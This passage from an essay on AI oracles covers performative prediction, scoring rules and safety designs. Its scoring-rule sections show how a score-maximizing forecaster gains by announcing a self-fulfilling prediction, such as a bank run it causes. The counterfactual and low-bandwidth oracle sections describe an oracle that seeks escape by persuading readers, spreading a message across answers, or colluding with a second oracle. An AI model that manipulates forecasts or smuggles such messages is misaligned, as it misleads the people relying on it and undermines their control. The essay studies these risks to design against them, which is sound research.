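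Bostrom offers a better reason to hope that an oracle would understand what we mean. He argues in *Superintelligence* that building a machine that can answer any question in ordinary language is as hard as building a general AI, and that anyone who managed it could probably also build a machine with "a decent ability to understand human intentions as well as human words." Today's language models are evidence for this, since they rarely need to be told that curing a patient means keeping the patient alive.

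An oracle must answer questions "the way the programmers meant them." In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky denies that this is a natural category, one that a machine would pick out just by studying the world. Even if a machine can work out what people mean, its builders still have to make it use that meaning when it answers. Training on human judgments helps, but it can only teach the meaning that those judgments reveal.

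The difficulty disappears if "yes" has an exact definition. Arbital's *Oracle* mentions a machine that would report only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory, so its "yes" would mean only that a proof exists. The article says people might be able to build such a machine safely, but it is unclear how they would use it "to save the world." Most questions people hoped to ask a superintelligence involve words like "cure," "safe" and "better," which have no such exact definition.

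### Can a machine look up what we should do?

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Karnofsky ran GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why it did not recommend this one. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best. He called this a tool, and described its instructions as two steps:

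1. Calculate which action *A* would maximize some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*.
2. Summarize the result for the user, including the likely effects of *A* and other actions that score well on *P*.

An agent has the same first step, but its second step is to carry out *A*. Karnofsky also distinguished tools from oracles. He thought people usually imagined oracles as agents with goals, either locked in a box or carefully designed to be helpful. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone.

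The design makes "What should we do?" answerable by adding *P*. "How should I get to the coast?" has no determinate answer until the traveler puts time ahead of tolls and scenery, which turns the question into "Which route is fastest?" In Karnofsky's scheme the traveler doesn't have to work out all these preferences in advance, because they can change a setting and try again if the suggested route looks unpleasant. This is an advantage over an advisor, since people often find out what they care about by looking at options.

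Yudkowsky replied later that year. Karnofsky had sketched a general-purpose tool as a computer program in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. Yudkowsky pointed out that the sketch began with a function that turned the user's request into a full measure of what the user wanted. Nobody knew how to write that function. In a route planner, *P* can be travel time, because the planner only proposes roads and few people have strong feelings about which road they take. A machine that can propose anything needs a *P* that covers everything the user would mind losing.

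He had made the point more forcefully in 2008, arguing that if an oracle can answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?", building it must be at least as hard as building an AI with good values, since the answer depends on what is right. Karnofsky could fairly reply that nobody has to ask the tool that question. He expected the tool to help people think the problem through by laying out its reasoning and predictions, and predicting what would happen under a given set of values doesn't require judging whether those values are right.

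Yudkowsky also doubted that the machine could find the best action even with *P* settled. A Rubik's Cube has an exact goal, and the effect of every move is known. It still took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. As of 2012, he wrote, no one could compute the shortest solution for every position. Each position has a shortest solution, but it may be impossible to find in practice. For harder problems, a tool will return a good plan, and its search method will partly determine which one.

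Karnofsky has a strong case for questions of the form "What would happen if we did this?", and Yudkowsky has a strong case that "What should we do?" can't be looked up in the same way. These two kinds of question are harder to separate than the two-step program suggests, because values also enter the second step. A city council that asks about flood defenses can't read every consequence of every plan for the next century, so somebody or something has to choose which consequences to put in the summary.

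In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace describes this problem in machines that preview their plans before acting. She argues that a preview helps only when the machine can identify which features of a plan might bother people but can't tell whether they would. If it has no information that the council cares about a salt marsh outside the city, its summary of the cheapest sea wall will give only the cost and the number of homes protected. The council may then approve the wall without learning that it drains the marsh.

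## Questions whose answer changes once it is announced

A question is performative if announcing an answer can change what the question is about. Whether there will be a run on a bank tomorrow is performative, because a forecast of a run may lead depositors to withdraw their money tonight, whereas a forecast of tomorrow's temperature has no effect on the weather. Performative questions fail the fourth of the six conditions, independence from being announced. They include many of the questions people most want a forecaster to answer, since prices, elections and traffic all depend partly on what people expect.

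### The dispute over public predictions

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes his 1928 argument that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that invalidates it. In one of his examples, Sherlock Holmes is fleeing from Moriarty by train and can ride to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty will be waiting at Dover, Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out and wait at the earlier station, in which case Holmes should ride on to Dover, and so on without end.

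Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect." In the myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother, and attempts to escape the prophecy bring it about.

Two replies from 1954, one by Herbert Simon and the other Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction in advance. Unlike a private prediction, a public one can affect the people it concerns, but a forecaster who knows how they will react can look for a figure that will be right after they have reacted.

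Simon's subject was election polls. Suppose that a candidate would win 56 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that some voters favor the underdog, so that each point by which a poll puts her above 50 percent costs her a fifth of a point. If *p* is the published figure, her actual share is

*f*(*p*) = 0.56 − 0.2 × (*p* − 0.5)

The function *f* is the reaction function, which gives what happens after each possible announcement. Publishing the private prediction of 56 percent gives her 54.8 percent, so the poll is wrong. Publishing 55 percent gives her exactly 55. That figure is a self-consistent answer, one that is still correct after it has been announced, or in symbols

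*f*(*p*) = *p*

If voters instead prefer a winner, and each point above 50 gains her a fifth of a point, the self-consistent answer is 57.5 percent.

The proof that some answer remains correct after it is announced needs only one assumption about the public, that its reaction is continuous, so tiny changes in the announcement never make the outcome jump. For a quantity that ranges from 0 to 1, let *f*(*p*) be the outcome when the forecaster announces *p*. The announcement is correct when the gap *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero. The gap can't be negative when the forecaster announces 0, because the outcome can't be lower than 0, and it can't be positive when the forecaster announces 1, because the outcome can't be higher than 1. Since the gap changes continuously, it must be zero for at least one announcement from 0 to 1. For a forecast of several figures at once, such as the prices of many goods,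 the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

### One self-consistent answer, several, or none

The poll has one self-consistent answer, but nothing in the proof limits the number. An example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, has three. A newspaper's AI publishes the chance *p* that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance is then

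*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The second term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of those forecasts is correct if the newspaper prints it. The question "How likely is a run on this bank?" therefore has three correct answers, and which one the newspaper prints affects whether people lose their savings.

Holmes's train is a case with no self-consistent answer. Suppose an oracle announces where Holmes will get off, both men read the answer, and Moriarty believes it. If the answer is Dover, Holmes gets off early, and if it is the earlier station, he rides to Dover. Announcing a probability of Dover instead doesn't help if Holmes always avoids the station the oracle rates as more likely and has a fixed habit for ties. His chance of going to Dover then drops from 1 to 0 as the forecast passes 50 percent, so it never equals the forecast. The proof doesn't apply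 because his reaction isn't continuous. If Holmes tossed a coin whenever the forecast was exactly 50 percent, that forecast would be correct.

Votes also come in whole numbers, so a real electorate can react only in steps. These steps are too small to matter in a country of millions, but they may matter in a committee of seven.

Even if a correct public prediction exists, forecasters may never find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. If only half of the voters in the poll example trusted the pollster, the reaction would be half as strong and the correct figure would be about 55.5 percent.

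Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a more general model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction is based on a very narrow class of data. Decades after the original claim, Emile Grunberg still held to a cautious version of it. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), he says that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction conceptually exists.

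Palacio-Vera's model helps explain why some performative questions are worse than others. It divides people into "hermits," who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers," who do the same as they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, the group settles at a stable outcome, and a public prediction can be correct if a private one can. When everyone is a tracker, a public prediction that people fully believe can come true even if no correct private prediction was possible. The forecaster then needs credibility more than knowledge, even if it is a machine designed only to give correct answers.

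### Models that change their own data

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source that no model can affect. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and called the resulting field performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a navigation app's fastest route may stop being the fastest when enough drivers take it. The opposite happens when a video site's model predicts that you will like a video, because the site then displays it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it.

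When using a model changes the data it is judged on, the model can be the best in two ways. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its use produces. This is the counterpart of a self-consistent answer. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error of all models when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data give no reason to change the model even if a quite different one would make smaller errors once people used it.

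Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. The pollster could do the same by publishing each result as the next forecast. Publishing 56 percent leads to a result of 54.8, publishing 54.8 leads to 55.04, and the figures approach 55. Each round leaves a fifth of the previous error because voters react to a change in the forecast by shifting the result a fifth as much. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the formula for measuring error is suitably smooth and curved. Without those assumptions, it may never settle.

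The theory also separates two ways of reducing error. Let φ be the model in use now and θ its replacement. The error of θ after release is

Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The first term is the error on today's data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The part in brackets is the change in error caused by the model's own effect on the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing it "steering". A video site can predict more accurately by learning what its visitors like or by narrowing their tastes until they are easier to predict, and the final error doesn't show which happened.

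This limits what we can learn about a forecaster from its accuracy. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an efficient method can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence the data. The proof uses a statistical standard of accuracy, so it doesn't supply the missing answer in the Holmes example. Perdomo also shows that these predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that a sound bank will fail can be accurate because it causes the failure.

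### Why scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

Someone who wants honest forecasts from an expert or a machine can pay for them with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecast according to what then happens. The rule is proper if reporting one's true expectation gives the highest expected score. A common one penalizes the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster announces *p*, the expected penalty works out as

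*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when *q* is one half. The second measures how far the announcement is from *q*. A forecaster who can't affect *q* can only reduce the second term, and minimizes it by announcing *q*.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules takes this lack of influence for granted, and that John McCarthy stated it as an explicit assumption in 1956. When the question is performative, *q* becomes *f*(*p*), and the forecaster can reduce the penalty by making the event more predictable. Applying the rule to Oesterheld and colleagues' bank gives these figures:

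| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Announcing that a run is certain earns the highest score, even though the announcement is inaccurate. It makes the bank's collapse 94.6 percent likely, when a different announcement would have kept the chance at 10 percent. An AI that maximizes its score and knows how readers will react would make this announcement even if it had no ill will toward the bank.

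Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only the honest report is best. For each such rule, some reaction functions have a single self-consistent answer, yet another announcement scores higher. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best announcement almost never matches the forecaster's real expectation, except possibly when some outcome has a probability of 0 or 1. Under the penalty formula, a small lie close to a self-consistent answer incurs almost no penalty, because the penalty is the square of a small number. But the lie shifts the event's probability roughly in proportion to the lie's size, and a shift in the right direction makes the event easier to predict.

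A simulation of questions with five possible outcomes used 948 randomly chosen linear reaction functions. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10. That is large enough to matter to someone making a decision, although random linear functions are a poor guide to how real audiences behave.

Better scoring rules fix some of this. If a question has only two outcomes, and we know a limit on how strongly announcements can move them, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design a rule that keeps the error as small as we like. But the rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. An expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near two thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half, and they prove that any rule with this guarantee has a similar defect. When there are several self-consistent answers, the rule also favors either the highest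 or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Changing how the machine learns works better than changing the formula. After each announcement, the trainer treats the resulting probabilities as fixed, moves the next announcement to whatever would score best against them, and repeats, much as the pollster did. Under a strictly proper rule, this process can settle only on a self-consistent answer. If there are several, the starting point determines which one. For the bank, a first forecast of 50 percent leads down to 10 percent and a first forecast of 70 percent leads up to 90. Both final forecasts are accurate once announced, but an accidental starting point in training can still ruin the bank.

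### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, were worried about a more drastic kind of influence. They assume the worst, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that gets its highest reward by escaping, and at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to influence readers:

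1. Someone asks for a number *F* that will become known later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer *o*.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer. Call this event *E*.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its operators switch it off. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule *S*.

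The reward is therefore *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. Only the erased cases can earn anything, so the oracle does best by giving the answer with the highest expected score in those cases. Nobody reads *o* in them, so *o* can't affect *F*, and a proper rule works as intended. The best report is

*o* = E(*F* | *E*)

This is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. It is a counterfactual answer, or a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, but people usually then get to read it.

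*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the safety benefit by separating two modes. In read mode, the answer can affect the world, but the machine gains nothing from that. The machine could gain from such an effect in reward mode, but its answer can't have one because nobody reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. If a forecast was published, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on cases where the forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not when forecasts were published.

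One company shows why. Its undisturbed profit is 6, so announcing *x* makes the profit

0.7 × 6 + 0.6*x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*

The counterfactual answer is 6, but announcing it raises the company's profit to 7.8. The self-consistent answer is 10.5, the solution to *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*. An investor who knew the formula could work out 7.8 in private, but publishing that figure would raise the profit again, to 8.88.

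In this experiment every published forecast is too low by the same proportion, so the oracle still ranks the companies correctly. For some questions, the counterfactual answer is also the one people need. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If an oracle predicts that a dam will fail and engineers repair it in response, the forecast is very useful even though it turns out to be wrong.

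### What a counterfactual oracle can be asked

Armstrong and O'Rourke limit the questions to things that people can specify fully and measure, because the automatic system has to score the answer on its own. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Otherwise the oracle isn't rewarded for getting the answer right.

The design also requires people not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle can foresee that they will, it predicts a world in which they read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence the design was meant to remove. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would show this restraint, because they want to know the answer and can easily rephrase the question.

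Two companies that each had an oracle would have the same problem. Each oracle would make its forecast as if nobody would read it but people would read the other's. In the example above, if one oracle predicts that the other will announce 6, its own forecast will be 7.8. The other's forecast will then be 8.88, and the two are consistent with each other only when both are 10.5. Two counterfactual oracles can therefore reach a self-consistent answer even though neither was supposed to look for one.

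In Holtman's version, the machine plans its answer inside a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, so nobody has to hide real answers. But the machine then has no records of people facing a blank screen to learn from. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question, from which they learned equally little.

### Consequence-blindness

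Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They argue that a counterfactual oracle is safe only to the extent that it has this property. Even when a machine describes a world in which nobody reads its answer, it could word the description to affect the real world, for example so that people ask it easier questions later. A machine that treats each question in isolation has no incentive to influence later questions, but it could still favor a self-fulfilling answer to the current one.

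Ordinary training doesn't determine which kind of oracle results. If the machine learns from historical records, its predictions never affected the outcomes, so a consequence-blind forecaster and a manipulative one would score equally well. Training may still favor the consequence-blind forecaster, because reporting an estimate is simpler than working out which report will score best. But Rubi and Johannes know of no way to make consequence-blindness more likely.

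### Short lists of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no," and neither is likely to persuade anyone to release a machine. People always read the answer, and the oracle gets its reward afterward.

Each reward has to cover only one question, or the oracle might spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could do the same together. If five bits is the longest safe message, asking two oracles for half of a ten-bit answer each is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

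This oracle can still make its predictions come true because people read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer, or that are at least "top answer preserving," meaning that the best answer when people don't read it is still the best answer when they do.

Suppose that three stocks would rise by 5, 4 and 1 percent next week, and someone asks an oracle which will do best. If being named adds half a point to a stock's rise, only the first stock is a correct answer, because naming the second lifts it to just 4.5 percent. A question like this, where naming a different answer does not make it the best one, is called top answer preserving. If being named adds two points, naming the second stock lifts it to 6 percent and makes that answer correct too, so the oracle can choose which of the two does best. Restricting the oracle to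 a short list of answers does not prevent this kind of influence, since even a "yes" can start a bank run.

### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes that nobody reads it, and anyone who has read it knows that this is false. The objection is strong for the investor, whose actual profit will be 7.8, not 6. It is weaker for the engineers at the dam, who want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

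Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers influence events, since people consult it in order to act on what they learn. The danger is that when several answers are self-consistent, the machine chooses among them. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct, although 0.8 is unstable because a slightly different announcement would lead away from it. An oracle that has to give one number therefore chooses the start-up's chance of success for the founder.

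The proposed alternative is to report a set of values, *C*. A reader may narrow the set down to any part of it, *C*′, and act on that part alone. Let *f*(*C*′) be the chance of success that results. Heitzig asks for the smallest set that satisfies

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ is a part of *C* }

A reader can't make such an answer false by acting on it, because the result is in the set whichever part they act on. Every outcome in the set is also one that some reading of the answer would bring about. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest set of this kind exists, which leaves the machine no choice to make. If the question isn't performative, the set contains only the ordinary answer.

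To find the set, the oracle starts with the outcome if it declined to answer, adds the outcome if it announced that value, and repeats this for every part of the growing set. In the start-up example, declining to answer gives a 0.4 chance of success. Announcing 0.4 lowers the chance to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would discourage people further, and the values fall toward 0.1. The smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few scattered points above that. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, so the founder never learns that a confident forecast would have come true.

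Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that must include every self-consistent answer. For the start-up, the answer is then the range from 0.10 to 0.90, which is too wide to be much help to a founder deciding whether to give up her job. In Heitzig's model, announcing that range leads to a chance of about 0.41. The oracle could calculate this figure but couldn't add it to the answer, because announcing 0.41 by itself would lower the chance to about 0.32.

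Sets can be more informative when the public's reaction is simpler. Suppose the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, and the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions to the single values in it. The smallest range then runs from the result of saying nothing to the self-consistent answer that repeated forecasts would approach. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, this range is 6 to 10.5.

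Someone still has to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, but people can set a rule for that in advance and in public. Heitzig suggests such a rule for cases where operators must select among several self-consistent answers from Scientist AI, a design that treats its own announcements as interventions from outside. The harder problem, which Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster also faced, is working out the reaction function. An oracle that reports sets must predict how people would respond to every answer it might give, but it only gets data on their response to the answer it gave.

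## Scientist AI and the single correct probability

Scientist AI is a proposed question-answering system that gives probabilities as answers and pursues no goals of its own. Its designers work at LawZero, a nonprofit. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started the Montreal organization in June 2025, and philanthropists provided $40 million. A counterfactual oracle still seeks a reward, but its designers set it up so that influencing people can't earn one. LawZero wants to avoid training a reward-seeking machine at all.

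*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in words and compares it to earlier oracles. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics. It consists of definitions, theorems and arguments, and reports no experiments. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

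### From a document to a probability

A query to Scientist AI is a statement, and the answer is the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and the answer is 0.05. Producing such a number takes five steps.

1. A program sorts the source material into records. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems become factual records. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when, which LawZero calls a communication act. For example, one record notes that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record is true although the claim is false.
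2. Each valid statement becomes a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A statement is valid if it describes something about the world that is either true or false. "Hello!" isn't valid, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is.
3. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given any conditions in the query. Its target is the posterior. To calculate this exactly, one would start with a prior, which gives every possible theory of the world some probability, and update it on the records. The answer to a query is then the average of what all the theories predict, weighted by their updated probabilities.
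4. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might bear on the query. If the query is whether a factory will close, the Explainer might propose "the newspaper that reported the closure is careful." The Predictor estimates how likely that is and how likely the closure would be in each case, and the system combines the results.
5. Ordinary code around the Predictor decides whether to release the number. If release looks too dangerous, the user gets the word "noprediction" instead.

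LawZero illustrates the last step with a user who asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that giving the user this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The 2026 version compares the chance of harm if the system releases the number with the chance if it doesn't, and withholds the number if the difference exceeds a set limit.

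Whenever a record reports that someone claimed something, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its intermediate statements. For the Flat Earth record, the Predictor must therefore estimate the probability that the Earth accelerates upward. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even a large number of such claims need not raise that probability. A shared false belief explains the claims better and fits everything else we know about the planet. This is an advantage over a language model trained to continue text, which may repeat a mistake because it is popular.

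Using statements instead of questions doesn't remove false presuppositions. In the village with no Sunday buses, someone could enter "The last Sunday bus leaves at 9 p.m." and get a probability near zero. That is correct, but the person may then try 8 p.m. and 10 p.m. They would find out that there are no Sunday buses only through a separate query or an intermediate statement from the Explainer.

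### Why the designers want one correct answer

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues stated that every query has "a unique correct probability (according to the world model)." They wanted this mainly for safety, because a single correct answer leaves a machine no choice among correct answers. If several answers were equally correct, a machine with hidden goals could choose the one that served those goals. In the bank example, an oracle could cause a run or prevent one, and its forecast would be accurate either way.

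The argument for uniqueness is short. The probability of *y* given *x* is

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x* and *y*) / P(*x*)

A prior and a set of records together fix the probabilities on the right, so the left side can have only one value. The 2026 paper requires a training objective whose error is zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query.

The one exception is when *x* is impossible. Both P(*x* and *y*) and P(*x*) are then zero, so their ratio, P(*y* given *x*), is undefined. An example is the probability of a flood given that a dam both held and failed. Any number would satisfy the training objective, much as one can prove both "yes" and "no" from a database that contains a contradiction. Bengio and colleagues propose detecting such queries and rejecting them.

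The words "according to the world model" limit the claim considerably. The unique probability depends on the prior, the records and the range of theories that the prior covers. The 2026 definition of honesty requires a Predictor to report the posterior without regard to the effects of its answer, but allows for the posterior itself to be mistaken.

### Two priors and one set of data

The 2025 proposal uses a prior that favors short theories. Each additional bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so

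P(theory | data) is proportional to 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

A theory's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose 40 patients, all under 60, have taken a new drug for a disease that nobody recovers from untreated, and the drug cured all of them. One theory is that the drug cures everyone, and another is that it cures only people under 60. A doctor asks whether it will cure a 70-year-old patient.

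In a language with a single word for "patient," the theory that the drug cures everyone is shorter than the theory that it cures younger adults, which needs an age limit. But a pharmacologist might prefer a language with separate basic words for younger and older adults, because their kidneys clear many drugs at different speeds. In that language, "cures younger adults" is shorter, because "cures everyone" needs both words. If these are the only two theories, the figures might be as follows.

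| Language | "Cures everyone" | "Cures only under 60" | Chance of curing the patient of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all patients | 20 bits | 22 bits | 80% |
| Separate words by age | 22 bits | 20 bits | 20% |

A difference of two bits makes the shorter theory four times as probable. Both theories predicted all 40 cures with certainty, so the data do not change those odds. Each answer is the unique correct probability according to its own world model, and neither language is unreasonable.

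More data will bring the two answers together only if the theories predict that data differently. Treating one patient of 70 would settle the question, but another 4,000 cures among patients under 60 would leave the answers at 80 and 20 percent. The 2026 paper assumes that its records eventually reveal everything observable that bears on which theory is right. That assumption is weakest for questions about situations nobody has been in before, and answers to such questions are a large part of what people want from a superintelligence.

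A defender could also point out that a program can translate between any two general-purpose languages, so a theory's length in one can differ from its length in the other by at most the length of the translator. But with a 100-bit translator in each direction, switching languages could still change the odds between two theories by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important question and left open whether their method is neutral enough between theories.

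### When no theory is right

The accuracy argument also requires that at least one theory in the range be correct. Suppose the range contains only two theories, one that a drug cures 30 percent of patients and one that it cures 70 percent, and the true figure is 55 percent. After 1,000 patients and 550 cures, the data favor the 70 percent theory by a factor of (0.7/0.3)¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁶ to 1. The posterior gives the next patient a 70 percent chance of a cure, and data from further patients will only raise the probability assigned to that wrong theory.

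Bengio and colleagues avoid such a narrow range by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code. Every known scientific theory can be written in one of these, so the assumption is plausible for an ideal machine. A real network can't examine all these theories. The 2025 paper compares the search to trying to find all the world's mountains with very poor eyesight and only an altimeter. Giving the machine every theory scientists have already proposed would help, but it could still miss a better one.

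Having a single correct probability therefore does more to make the Predictor safe than to make its answers true. If people fix the language and the records in advance, a perfectly trained Predictor cannot adjust its answers to manipulate anyone, even if those answers are wrong. But whoever chooses the prior and the records can still influence the answers. Bengio and colleagues recognize that someone could do this deliberately, and leave that problem outside their analysis.

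Since no real Predictor will match the posterior exactly, the 2026 paper also argues that an imperfect one is unlikely to be dangerous. Its main theorem states that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most

*C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialized ones with similar training error, and *C* limits how much training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect both to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and the training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. But nobody can calculate either number directly.

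Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to make 10,000 particular errors to cause the harm in question. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, independently of the others, only a fraction of 10^(−20,000) would make them all. The theorem sensibly doesn't assume independence, because a single misunderstanding of "harm" could produce all 10,000 errors together. They acknowledge that a consistent misreading could be dangerous, and argue that such misreadings should be rare too.

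### Claims that may be neither true nor false

The 2026 paper raises the objection that its own first step, sorting text into true-or-false statements, seems to require a view on contested claims. For example, philosophers disagree about whether moral claims merely express attitudes. If the designers treat "torture is wrong" as true or false, they reject that view, and if they refuse to, they accept something like it.

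Bengio and colleagues reply that the records only need to report who said what. "A said that torture is wrong" is true or false whatever the status of "torture is wrong," so the Predictor can learn from the sentence without assuming anything about the moral claim. They then limit their guarantee to determinate claims, and write that the system isn't guaranteed to find moral truths, if there are any.

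This reply works well for "Red is the best color," the paper's own example of an invalid statement. The sorting program records that Yoshua said it, and a user can ask whether Yoshua really prefers red or how many people do. Those questions have answers, even though the Predictor may have to infer a preference it can't observe. Users lose little if the system won't say which color is best. But the program has to distinguish this statement from similar ones like "Red is the best color for a warning light," which is partly a claim about what drivers notice, and experiments can test that.

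Vague statements are harder, and the paper's example of a valid statement is vague. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" would fail the clarity test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether a few minutes of freezing drizzle at the airport counts. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance of unmistakable rain and a 2 percent chance of nothing but such drizzle, and half of the reasonable readings count drizzle as rain. The probability is then 4 + (half of 2) = 5 percent, the same figure as in LawZero's example. If it only drizzles that day, the probability rises to 50 percent, and no further observation of the weather can change it.

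Bengio and colleagues want doubt about what a statement means to appear as uncertainty in the answer. That is reasonable if the person asking had one reading in mind and the machine can't tell which. If the person had no particular reading in mind, the 50 percent doesn't measure uncertainty about anything, yet the mathematics still assigns the variable a value of 0 or 1 in every possible world.

Considering several readings of a rule is a clear strength in the safety check. In the 2025 version, the system estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a rule, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Suppose a hospital forbids its software to share patient information, and an AI agent wants to send a newspaper the number of patients on each ward. The rule may or may not cover totals. Blocking the message is sensible in either case,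 because a person can still approve it. But this caution doesn't help a user who wants to know what the rule means.

The reply is weakest for moral claims, because of the rule about intermediate statements. Once the sorting program records "A said that torture is wrong" as a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of "torture is wrong" among its statements, and the Predictor must give it a probability. If the program instead records the sentence as an expression of attitude, like the remark about red, "torture is wrong" never becomes a true-or-false variable. The designers still have to take a side, though at a later point than in the objection.

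A probability for "torture is wrong" would also be hard to interpret. The design relies on facts being good explanations of what people say. If many chemists report that a compound dissolves in water, the simplest explanation is usually that it does. People might likewise condemn torture because it is wrong, or they might condemn it because of upbringing, law and sympathy, without any further moral fact. The posterior would give the claim a definite probability in either case, so the probability wouldn't show that the claim has a definite truth value.

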